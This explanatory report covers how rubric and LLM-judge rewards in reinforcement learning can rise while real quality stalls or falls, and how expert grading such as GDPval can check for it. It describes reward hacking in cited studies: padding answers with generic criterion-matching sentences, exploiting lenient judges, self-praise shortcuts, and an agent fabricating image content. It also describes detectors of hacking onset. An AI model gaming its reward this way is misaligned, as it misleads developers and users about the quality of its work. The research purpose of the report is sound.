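# Expert-graded evaluations of real work as a check on gains from judged rewards

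## Judged rewards and why they need an outside check

A judged reward is a score that one language model gives to another model's output and that a developer uses to train the second model. Developers use such scores where no automatic test of correctness exists, as with most professional work, such as legal memos, financial models and slide decks. However, the score can rise without the work getting better. One way to check for this is to have professionals grade the model's output on realistic tasks and compare their grades with the training score.

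### How a score trains a model

In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task, and a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number. An update to the model's parameters then makes the better-scoring attempts more likely and the others less likely. Group relative policy optimization, a common variant, compares attempts at the same task. Each attempt's "advantage" is its score minus the group's mean, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. The update uses only the score, so if a memo scores well because of its third paragraph, the update makes the whole memo more likely, including its bad parts.

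For mathematics and code, the reward is easy to compute. A program compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the code against tests, and returns 1 or 0. Tone and length don't affect the result.

A legal memo has no answer key. Two good lawyers would write different memos on the same question, so neither memo could be graded by comparing it with the other. A good memo finds the point the client's decision depends on, reads the authorities correctly and leaves out the rest. A program can check only part of a financial model. It can confirm that the balance sheet balances, but not that 8% growth is a sensible assumption for the company.

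*Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, divides the grading of office tasks between programs, which check exact values and the state of the files, and a language model, which scores the open-ended parts from 0 to 10. The researchers picked 1,000 example runs by the program's score, 1,000 by the model's score and 1,000 by the average of the two, and trained a model to imitate each set. On APEX-Agents, a benchmark of tasks from banking, consulting and corporate law, the trained models scored 10.9, 11.2 and 15.4, respectively. The parts that no program can mark therefore seem to carry information that training needs, which would be lost if judged scores were dropped altogether.

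Automatic measures also fail. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that a model trained to make slides, with rewards for common structural and aesthetic properties, learned to cut off overlong content and manipulate the spacing. *AeSlides* (2026), which also concerns slide generation, says that developers can usually diagnose and correct such behavior when the measure is explicit, but that a model judge's scores are more opaque. For example, a slide whose text stops mid-sentence is much easier to spot than a judge's preference for confident prose.

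### Two kinds of judged reward

The simpler kind is an overall score. The training judge (the model whose assessments supply the reward) reads the task and the answer and gives a mark from 1 to 10, which the developer rescales to between 0 and 1. Sometimes the judge also gets a reference answer for comparison.

The other kind uses a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one task, each of which the judge marks as met or not met. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the reward in its simplest form, as the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight:

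$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 if not. Developers vary the details, for instance by adding penalties for particular errors.

Gunjal and colleagues got their best results when the judge read the rubric and then gave one overall mark. Compared with training on an overall mark given without a rubric, this raised scores on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics by physicians, by up to 31% in relative terms. But the same model, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the training scores and marked the test. The relative gain on GPQA-Diamond was 7%, which a lenient judge could not have inflated because the test's multiple-choice science questions have fixed answers. The difference between the two figures doesn't measure the judge's error, because they come from different subjects and training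 data.

A rubric score can rise for the wrong reason. In an invented example, a tenant wants to know whether it may end its lease early, and a model drafts the memo.

| Criterion | Weight | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the termination clause | 3 | met | met |
| Applies the clause correctly to the tenant's facts | 3 | not met | not met |
| Gives a clear recommendation | 2 | met | met |
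| States the assumptions behind the advice | 1 | not met | met |
| Addresses the risk of a dispute | 1 | not met | met |
| **Reward** | | **5/10 = 0.5** | **7/10 = 0.7** |

The second draft only adds two sentences to the first: the advice assumes the client's account of the facts is complete, and any dispute with a landlord brings cost, delay and uncertainty. Both would be true in almost any lease memo, and a supervising lawyer would delete them. The memo still gets the law wrong on the tenant's facts.

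People who design rubrics know about this problem. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) instructs a rubric-writing model to avoid criteria that an answer can satisfy with templates, keyword stuffing, excessive length or superficial coverage. A model may not be able to follow that instruction fully, since it would have to foresee every shortcut for meeting each criterion.

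### The proxy–gold gap

The score that training optimizes is the proxy score. It stands in for something the developer actually wants, and the best available measure of that is the gold score, which for professional work means the verdict of professionals. The proxy–gold gap is the amount by which improvement on the proxy score exceeds improvement on the gold score since training began:

$$\text{gap}_t = (P_t - P_0) - (G_t - G_0)$$

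$P$ is the proxy score, $G$ is the gold score, and $t$ marks a checkpoint, a version of the model saved at a given point in training. In the lease memo example, the proxy score gained 0.2. If the lawyer rates both memos at 0.5, the gold score gained nothing, and the gap is 0.2. The subtraction only makes sense if both scores are on the same scale. A rubric fraction and a lawyer's preference between two memos are not, so in practice one may have to convert them or only check whether both are still rising.

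Training can improve the work even when there is a gap between the proxy and gold scores. If the proxy score rises by 0.2 and the gold score by 0.1, the work is better, but by less than the training curve indicates. Overoptimization, which is worse, means training past the point where a higher proxy score brings a higher gold score. Beyond that point, the developer pays for computation that adds nothing or makes the work worse, while the training curve keeps rising as before.

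Someone has to measure the gold score to see any of this. A gold check is one round of gold scoring applied to a model during or after training and never used as its reward. Expert verdicts that feed back into training become another score to optimize, so they would then need a further check.

### Why the gap can widen under an unchanged judge

A judge with a fixed rate of error inflates scores by a changing amount during training, because the model's outputs change. Suppose the judge's score is true quality plus an error, and the errors average out to zero over the untrained model's outputs. Training favours the attempts with the highest scores, which have high quality, an error in their favour, or both. After many updates, the model produces more of whatever the judge overrates, and the errors no longer average out to zero.

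Suppose the model writes four lease memos, three plain ones that score 0.5 and one with the boilerplate that scores 0.7. The mean is 0.55, so each plain memo has an advantage of −0.05 and the padded one has +0.15 (before any division by the standard deviation). The update makes padding more common. Once all four memos contain it, the padding no longer gives any of them an advantage, and the update favors some other difference that raises the score. That could equally be a correct reading of the clause or another sentence that only sounds like one. Correct readings are harder to produce than plausible sentences, so as the easy real improvements run out, a growing share of the remaining score gains will probably come from sentences that only sound correct.

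A judge's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy later. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that wrong credits made up a rising share of a weak judge's new credits as training went on.

Some developers also train the judge. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify, and rubrics with a judging model for the rest. The judging model is the model being trained, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its answers. The developers describe the resulting scores as highly robust. That may be right, but the model could also overlook the same flaws when judging as when answering, and its own scores can't show whether it does.

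### What a higher score leaves open

When a judged reward goes up, three things remain uncertain, and they call for different checks.

**Did the judge apply the criteria correctly?** Suppose the fourth criterion in the lease rubric had been "states the assumptions specific to this lease". The generic sentence doesn't meet that criterion, so a judge that gives credit for it has made a mistake. A more careful marker using the same rubric would catch it. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for such mistakes by having a reference panel of several strong models from different developers re-mark the same answers against the same criteria.

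**Did the criteria capture quality?** The judge applied the rubric in the table correctly, since the memo does include the assumptions. A lawyer who re-marked the memo with that rubric would also give it 0.7. Only a lawyer who read it as a memo, without the rubric, would report that nothing had improved. Using a stronger judge in training did not remove this problem in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the untrained one.

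The Accio Team (2026), in *Occamy-1.0*, came to a similar view after training an agent (a model that works through many steps with tools and files) on graded office tasks. They call such a reward "necessarily an incomplete specification of good behavior". When some tasks needed an image-reading service that the agent could not reach, it made up plausible content, which could earn reward. An audit of 4,352 recorded attempts confirmed only four cases of reward hacking, all on one task. This is reassuring about tampering with the grader, which the audit was meant to detect, but much less informative about padding, because the audit counted ordinary errors and incomplete work only if the agent used them to influence the evaluation.

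**Does the gain carry over to new work?** A model might learn to write good lease memos for this kind of rubric without getting better at employment disputes. Testing for this requires tasks that the training did not include. The test can use the same judge, so it can answer this question while leaving the other two unanswered.

### Judged rewards for office work

By late 2026 researchers were training office agents this way. In *Agent-R²*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Zhejiang University and Baidu built 4,000 tasks around real files from the web, each with about 15 rubric criteria. They trained a small model to imitate a stronger model's expert runs on 3,000 of the tasks, then used reinforcement learning on the other 1,000. In the second stage the agent produced a deliverable (the finished work product, such as a report or spreadsheet), and Qwen3.6-Plus, which had also written the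 rubrics, graded it from page images, cell values and formulas. The agent received a reward of zero if it produced no file.

The test was GDPval, OpenAI's set of tasks from 44 occupations. *DAYJOB* (2026) describes it as having experts compare model and human deliverables without knowing which is which. Pan and colleagues used the tasks, but no professional read the files. Instead, Gemini-3.1-Pro marked the work against GDPval's rubrics, and the score rose from 32.4% to 45.3% after imitation and to 51.0% after reinforcement learning. A third developer's model gave the same deliverables about 52%, which is decent evidence that the gain doesn't come from a quirk of Qwen's. Some of the other measurements also point to real improvement. For example, the share of deliverables with leftover placeholder text fell from 12.5% to 5.7%. However, a reinforcement learning run without the rubric reward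 reached 49.5%, so the rubric accounts for perhaps 1.5 points.

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning*, ran a harder test of whether gains from judged rewards carry over to other tasks. At the data company Surge AI, they trained Kimi-K2.7, an open-weight model, to answer questions about long professional documents in a single reply, graded against rubrics written by domain experts. The average reward rose from 0.37 in the first tenth of the reinforcement learning run to 0.67 in the last tenth. They then tested the model on 220 GDPval tasks that required using tools and producing finished files, neither of which was part of the training. The mean rubric score on these tasks rose from 0.571 before training to 0.746 after. GPT-5.4 Mini judged both the training and the test, so anything it scores too highly could have raised both results.

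Most of the headline gain seems to come from turning in usable work where there had been none. Before training, 54 of the 220 tasks earned no credit, and afterwards only 10 did. Among the tasks that earned some credit, the average rose only from about 0.76 to about 0.78, though the tasks that newly earned credit may be harder, which would lower the second figure. A client would notice the additional usable work, but it is not the same as better memos. An earlier training stage, which used written feedback and no reward, had already brought the mean to 0.742. The final mean of 0.746 also comes from only one of three evaluation runs. Mehta and colleagues set the other two aside because about 40% of the attempts in them ended after a single message.

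The supply of tasks for this kind of training is growing quickly. *WorkGenesis* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a single model, GLM-5.2, to construct, attempt and audit 20,000 office tasks across 65 occupations, with about 42 rubric items per task. The audit repeats until it finds no defective items, so its final count of zero defects follows from the stopping rule. The team has so far used the tasks only for imitation and names reinforcement learning as a next step.

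Professionals can't grade as fast as reinforcement learning requires. One pass through Mehta and colleagues' 865 tasks, with eight attempts at each and about 11 criteria per attempt, takes some 76,000 judgements. Experts will therefore grade only a small sample of what the training judge grades, at a few points in the run. The practical question is how cheap, frequent and independent of the training judge their checks must be to detect a widening gap between the judge's scores and the experts' while the developer can still act on it.

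## How the gap opens during training

In 2026 several research groups trained models on rubric scores and had stronger models grade the answers during training. Their results are the best available guide to what an expert check would have to detect. Sometimes the gap opened because the model fooled the training judge, and sometimes because it satisfied an incomplete rubric. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of an incomplete rubric. If the only criterion is naming the capital of France, an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks.

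### One model, two training judges

Mahmoud and colleagues separated the two problems most carefully. At Scale AI, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric. In each subject, one run used a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, with all other settings the same. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the answers against the same rubrics, counting a criterion as met only if all three models agreed that it was. The panel's scores were never used as a reward.

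On the untrained model's answers, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and most of its mistakes were in giving undeserved credit. In science, it wrongly gave credit on 19.8% of criteria and wrongly withheld it on 4.4%.

With the weak judge, the training score kept rising almost to the end of both runs. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. By the panel's marking, the model was still better than before training, but it had not improved over the last 200 steps.

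To see what the model was learning at each stage, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at new credits. Every 25 steps the model answered the same 300 test prompts, and they picked out the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel models reject:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum_{c \in A_t \cap B_t} w_c}{\sum_{c \in A_t} w_c}$$

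Here $A_t$ is the set of criteria, across all the test prompts, that the judge newly credits at checkpoint $t$. $B_t$ is the set that all three panel models mark as not met, and $w_c$ is the weight of criterion $c$. If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. A criterion that only two panel models reject doesn't count as an error, so the rate probably understates the errors.

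With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. For models with 14 and 32 billion parameters trained on the medical prompts with the weak judge, the rate also rose by about 25 percentage points, so using a larger model doesn't avoid the problem.

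The exploitation rate counts only new credits, not old or lost ones, so a rate of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the reward is false. Some of the rise in this rate would probably happen even if the model just stopped improving. Answers vary a little between checkpoints, so a few borderline criteria flip to "met" each time. Once the real improvements run out, these flips make up most of the new credits. The fall in the panel's score is better evidence that training went on too long.

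HealthBench scores, graded by GPT-4.1, showed a similar pattern. With the weak judge, the medical model's score rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues say the model lost a quarter of its gain, but by the scores they list, it lost about a fifth. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed near that level. The decline under the weak judge is only about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, which professionals grading a few dozen tasks would almost certainly miss.

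### How a judge gets fooled

Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to diagnose 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly gave credit for a criterion. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. In 35%, the judge inferred something the answer didn't state. The other 29% were loose matches, such as an answer on the right topic that made a different claim from the required one. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, and the proportions hardly changed during training. So the model seems to have learned to produce more answers that led to the kinds of mistakes the judge was already making. A developer could therefore learn a good deal about the likely kinds of error by auditing the judge before training, but not how common they will become.

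*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested whether a judge's credit depends on the required content. The researchers took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever satisfied a particular criterion, leaving the general remarks in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted general remarks instead, the judges still gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. GPT-5.5 may have left some of the required content in the answers, which would make the judges look worse than they are, but it would have had to do so very often to explain how often they gave credit after that content was supposed to be gone.

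In one of Fan and Yoon's examples, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The answer only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met. If the judge rewards this remark as much as the question, training does not favor asking the question. When Fan and Yoon trained a model with each of these judges, the reward rose while the score from a panel of three stronger models fell.

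### A strong judge with an incomplete rubric

A better judge may not be enough to close the gap. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by comparing the final model from the strong-judge medical run with the untrained model on 500 prompts. The three panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not. Both comparisons had a clear winner on 432 prompts, and on 304 of these the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it.

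The panel models also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities, again without the rubric:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The content of the rubrics may explain why only completeness improved. Mahmoud and colleagues calculate that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewards the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of presentation, and only 8.6% concerns the absence of errors or unwanted material. Listing what a good medical answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. During training, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria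 met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Among the larger categories, the share met rose most for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims. The share of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with meeting presence criteria, so the model probably made more errors mainly because it made more claims.

*From Refuse to Richness* (2026), a study of factual errors in long answers, similarly reports that a reward based only on rubrics sharply raised rubric coverage while the accuracy of the answers' grounding collapsed. In early runs with a reward based only on factual support, the answers instead quickly became shorter, since writing fewer sentences is the safest way to avoid unsupported ones.

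The 78.4% figure depends partly on the judges' instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues told the rubric-free judges to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. That rule is reasonable for medical advice, but it penalizes the kind of answer that training had produced. The effect was much weaker on HealthBench prompts, where training made the model's answers 1.7 times as long instead of 2.8 times. On those prompts, the rubric-free judges preferred the untrained model in about 57% of the cases with a clear winner, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24.

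GPT-5.4's overall rating fell less with the strong judge than with the weak one, by 0.95 points rather than 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 rather than 1.65 in science. But even in science, the trained model won only 37.6% of the rubric-free comparisons.

### Missing criteria, or the way they add up?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal with other models and partly disputes the explanation. The paper trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and then scored it on HealthBench in two ways, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge both times. The score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the detailed criteria for each case, which resemble the training rubrics. It fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of physician-written criteria for whether the answer gets the decision right for the particular user. The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters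 and failed both physician criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in verbose text.

The proposed cause of the gap is that the reward sums the criteria, so a model can miss the one decision that matters and make up the points with easy extras. This was tested by editing the untrained model's answers on 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9, which is no more than the effect of a harmless paraphrase.

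To test the explanation, the researchers grouped the criteria without changing their wording and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. The trained model then scored 34.9 on the physicians' criteria instead of 26.0, recovering about a third of the loss. Tripling the weight of the critical criteria, with smaller adjustments to other weights, didn't help, and neither did halving the maximum answer length, which made answers 42% shorter. Adding up credit for individual criteria therefore seems to cause part of the loss, but most of the loss remained after the researchers changed how credit was given. Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation could account for some of the rest.

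The reversal occurs in some domains but not others. When judges compared answers without a rubric, both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in medicine and the trained one in creative and practical writing, where it won nearly every comparison that had a clear winner. In science the judges disagreed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in about 99% of pairs with a clear winner, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained one in about 90%. A developer who used only one of them as the gold judge would be confident in the result either way, but these results don't show which judge is right.

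### A warning sign inside the model

Panels of strong models are expensive to run at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a signal that uses only the model in training, the self-internalization gap. It measures how far the model has learned to write, without seeing the rubric, as it would if it saw the rubric.

At each checkpoint the model writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts with the rubric included in its instructions. The researchers then compute the log-probability that the model assigns to each of those answers, averaged per token, once without the rubric in view and once with it:

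$$\Delta_t = \text{mean}\left[\ell^{\text{without}} - \ell^{\text{with}}\right]$$

The difference is normally negative, because the answers are more likely when the model can see the rubric. As the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria, $\Delta_t$ moves toward zero. If it stalls or moves away from zero again, the model has stopped learning to meet those criteria, even if the training judge's score is still rising. The answers written with the rubric in view are a sensible target because, in medicine, the panel gave them 0.75 before any training, compared with 0.25 for the model's ordinary answers.

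Within each of the four main runs, the signal's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the signal peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. The training judge's score peaked at or near the last checkpoint in all four. In medical runs with the weak judge at three model sizes, stopping where $\Delta_t$ peaked lost at most 0.13% in panel score, while stopping where the training score peaked lost 0.45% to 1.81%.

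However, the signal can only detect when the judge is being fooled. Both $\Delta_t$ and the panel score it tracks depend on the rubric, so neither can reveal a criterion the rubric lacks. In the strong-judge runs, $\Delta_t$ kept improving to the end, even though rubric-free judges preferred the untrained model. $\Delta_t$ could help a developer decide when to pay for an expert check, but a good value doesn't justify skipping the check.

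### Scores that rise, peak and fall

A model might also do well on tasks like those in training while getting worse on others. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics and tested them every 20 steps on benchmarks with different rubrics. The training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same test answers.

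For the 8-billion-parameter model in medicine, both scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score on the same answers rose to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 points. In science, the gold score had fallen about 22 points from its peak by step 600, a drop that even a small expert check should detect. When the judges disagreed, the training judge was almost always the more lenient one. Late in training in medicine, it credited about 40% of all criteria against the gold judge's verdict. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the same pattern for ordinary model judges, where the training judge's scores rise and a gold-standard judge's scores eventually fall.

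Yang and colleagues' remedy is to leave out a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step. All attempts at the same prompt are graded on the same reduced rubric, so they can be compared fairly. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion earns no reward when that criterion is left out. With half the criteria left out, the 8-billion-parameter model's average gold score over steps 400 to 600 was 30.1 in medicine, up from 28.2 with the full rubric, and 57.4 in science, up from 50.4.

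The science gain looks substantial, but the medical one could be chance. The researchers ran almost every setting only once. The one dropout setting they ran twice, with a 4-billion-parameter model in medicine, scored 26.2 and 23.1, while the run without dropout scored 23.2.

Dropout slowed the decline without preventing it, and it barely changed the peaks. The ordinary science run had a gold score of 67.5 at its best checkpoint, ten points above the late average with dropout. Stopping at that checkpoint would have worked better than using dropout and continuing to train, which is a good reason to check during the run as well as after it.

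### Planting a bias on purpose

In ordinary training, nobody knows which biases the judge has or when the model begins to exploit them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by adding a known bias. One judge scored each answer against the rubric, and a second looked for a particular feature, such as a sentence praising the answer itself. The reward was the first judge's score, plus 0.5 if the feature was present. The first judge's score also served as the gold score, so the researchers could see the reward diverge from it.

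They trained Qwen3-4B with four such biases on each of two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. They dated the onset of hacking to the step at which the bonus had visibly raised the average reward and the feature had become common among top-scoring answers. Six of the eight runs reached that point:

| Feature that earned the bonus | Onset on VerInstruct | Onset on HealthBench |
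|---|---|---|
| Particular words or phrases | step 116 | step 91 |
| Warm closing phrases | none | step 68 |
| Praise of its own answer | step 478 | step 460 |
| A fixed layout | step 301 | none |

The bonus was the same size each time, so its size can't explain why the onsets varied so widely. Wang and colleagues found that features which already tended to appear in good answers early in training caught on first. Self-praise was more common in poor answers and took much longer to catch on. Once a shortcut caught on, its frequency usually rose fast, by at least 40% over the next 100 steps in every hacked run except the one with the fixed layout. The timing of checks therefore matters, since in the self-praise runs a clean result at step 400 would have been little evidence of a clean result at step 500.

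The researchers also built an agent to find the onset from the training logs. It has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and combined score, but not the gold score or the bonus. It compares early and late answers to identify a possible shortcut, then narrows down when that shortcut spread. The better version was off by an average of 20 steps across the six hacked runs and cost about five cents a run. Simpler monitors, which judged samples from 16 fixed steps without comparing them, missed three of the six.

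This is cheap enough for any developer to run, but it was tested under favorable conditions. The test covered only runs in which hacking had occurred, so it gives no false-alarm rate, and the agent read the logs after training had finished. The planted shortcuts also leave visible traces in the text, while a confident misreading of a clause in a legal memo may not.

### Could the gold judge's bias produce these curves?

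All of this evidence depends on the gold judges, which have biases too. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias can't explain their results, because it would shift a judge's whole curve up or down without bending it. To test the argument, write the gold judge's score as true quality $Q$ plus a bias $b$. The change since the start of training is then:

$$G_t - G_0 = (Q_t - Q_0) + (b_t - b_0)$$

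The argument is correct if the bias is constant, because the last bracket is then zero and a falling gold score means falling quality. But a judge's bias usually depends on the answers it grades, and training changes those answers. Suppose quality stays at 0.50 while answers grow from 2,000 to 6,000 characters. For every extra 1,000 characters, whatever they contain, the gold judge subtracts 0.02 and the training judge adds 0.02. The gold score falls to 0.42 and the proxy score rises to 0.58, so the curves diverge although the answers are no worse. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't rule out a bias that changes in this way.

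The bias can also hide a real decline if the gold judge gives higher scores to the style that training produces. Something like this may have happened in Wang and colleagues' experiments. The VerInstruct model that learned to praise itself scored 23.7 on IFBench, a test of following instructions, while the model trained without a planted bias scored 33.3. On Arena-Hard, where a model judge compares whole answers, the self-praising model scored 10.5 and the other model 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge favored the hacked style.

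A changing bias probably doesn't explain most of the decline in Yang and colleagues' runs. Their gold judge gave yes-or-no verdicts on specific criteria, which depend less on taste than an overall mark does. At step 600 the training judge passed about the same share of criteria with and without rubric dropout, but the gold judge passed more with it, especially on criteria that need real content. The 8-billion-parameter model met 44.0% of the context-awareness criteria with half the rubric left out, compared with 31.3% without dropout. The science collapse is harder to interpret because every answer from the ordinary run reached the maximum length late in training, so some of the 22-point drop may come from answers being cut off. Cut-off answers are a real defect, but the size of that effect depends on the length limit the researchers set.

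This objection applies more strongly to the rubric-free comparisons, because a judge's taste in length directly affects an overall preference. In both studies that used such comparisons, the judges were also instructed to consider padding or verbosity.

### How closely the models match people

Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with medical and science experts on about 3,200 criterion labels in each field. They used macro-F1, a measure of agreement that weights "met" and "not met" labels equally and reaches 100 at full agreement. The panel models scored between 79.4 and 81.3, within the range earlier studies found between human graders. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62 against physicians' labels on a similar measure with a maximum of 1, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. The difference was larger on complex responses, at 0.45 against 0.57.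 In Wang and colleagues' study, two authors scored answers from 24 training steps, and the gold judge's scores differed from theirs by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

These figures are respectable, but the strong training judge did just as well as the panel in Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison, scoring 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science. When the panel rejects a fifth of that judge's new credits, human experts might therefore agree with the judge on some of them. The weak judge scored 76.3 and 74.5, so the panel's rejections of its credits are more believable, though the difference in scores is smaller than the training curves might suggest.

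The experts also marked answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not by the models in the experiment. Their agreement with the panel measures how well the panel marks ordinary answers, and it could be lower on the long, criterion-filled answers that appear late in training. The experts marked only single criteria and never compared whole answers without a rubric, so the most worrying result, the 78.4% preference for the untrained model, comes entirely from the judgments of three language models.

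## How experts compare finished work

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to compare whole answers. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) instead used people who do the work for a living. Their paper describes the procedure in enough detail for another developer to copy it. They designed it to measure how close models come to professionals, though, so a developer who wants to know whether training has improved a model should change some of it.

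### Building the tasks

The OpenAI researchers began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector they picked up to five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. An occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, were digital. This gave 44 occupations, including lawyers, registered nurses, mechanical engineers and concierges.

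Choosing occupations by wages suits a claim about the economy better than a check on a training run, because most of the grading would go to work the model wasn't trained on. Only five of the 220 tasks in GDPval's graded subset come from lawyers, so a developer who had trained a model on legal memos would learn little about its memos from grading the full set. The developer would do better to draw most tasks from the occupations in the training data, where the model has had the chance to exploit the judge, and a few from other occupations to see whether the gains carry over.

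OpenAI required its experts to have at least four years of experience in their occupation, and the average was 14. Candidates also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Fewer than 10% of applicants contributed tasks. Experts based the tasks on their own past work and, for each one, supplied a request, any files needed, and the finished deliverable. About two thirds of the tasks have at least one reference file.

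Each task then went through at least three reviews, and five on average. A generalist checked that the task met the project's requirements. Someone from the same occupation checked that it was representative and that a colleague could complete it with the material provided. Another expert then worked with the task's writer until the task was good enough. A model also screened submissions for problems such as missing files or tasks that seemed to take only five minutes, but the writers could ignore the feedback.

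This produced 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation. The 220-task subset has five per occupation, and OpenAI has published the requests and reference files for those tasks. By the experts' own estimates, the median task in the subset takes a professional about five hours and the longest takes 100. The paper gives the average as 404 minutes in one place and 9.49 hours in another.

These reviews are worth copying even in a small check, because a model can lose on an ambiguous request by guessing wrongly what the author wanted, and the developer may mistake the loss for a sign of worse work. The graders rated 89% of the requests in the subset as well specified.

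The mix of file types also needs to stay the same from one check to the next. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons on plain-text tasks and 48% on PowerPoint files. The format may not be the cause of this difference, since different occupations produce different kinds of file. But a check with more slide decks than the last could easily show a gain that didn't come from training.

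### From request to verdict

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' *GDPval* slides (2026), from the machine-learning conference ICLR, show a task alongside the human's deliverable and GPT-5's. The task comes from a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii, which lets new and prospective members stay on the property while they buy or build a home. The concierge team handles the reservations and needs a PDF that explains the procedure to staff. The PDF should include screenshots, carry professional branding and work both in print and on screen. The request comes with two Word files, one with the steps and one with the screenshots.

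The grader works in the same occupation. They receive the request, the two Word files and the deliverables, which are not labeled as human or model work. OpenAI removed model names from the file names, though a model's style can still identify it. According to Patwardhan and colleagues, the grader ranks the deliverables by how well each fulfills the request given its reference files, classifies the model's work as better than, as good as or worse than the human's, and writes down their reasons.

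For the golf club, a grader would check that no step is missing, that each screenshot sits next to the step it illustrates and that a new colleague could follow the result. A concierge would also notice in the first paragraph if the text addressed the club's members instead of its staff. A rubric could list the first three checks but probably wouldn't mention the last, because nobody writing it would expect a model to make that mistake.

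The model attempts each task three times, because its work varies between attempts, and three people grade each attempt. That makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. Each comparison takes over an hour on average, and 109 minutes when the grader is new to the task. Grading one model in full would therefore take one person about a year of work.

The main result is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which graders rate the model's deliverable as at least as good as the one it is compared with. If the nine verdicts on the golf club task were four "better", one "as good as" and four "worse", the model's win-or-tie rate on that task would be 5/9, or 56%.

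### How far the graders agree

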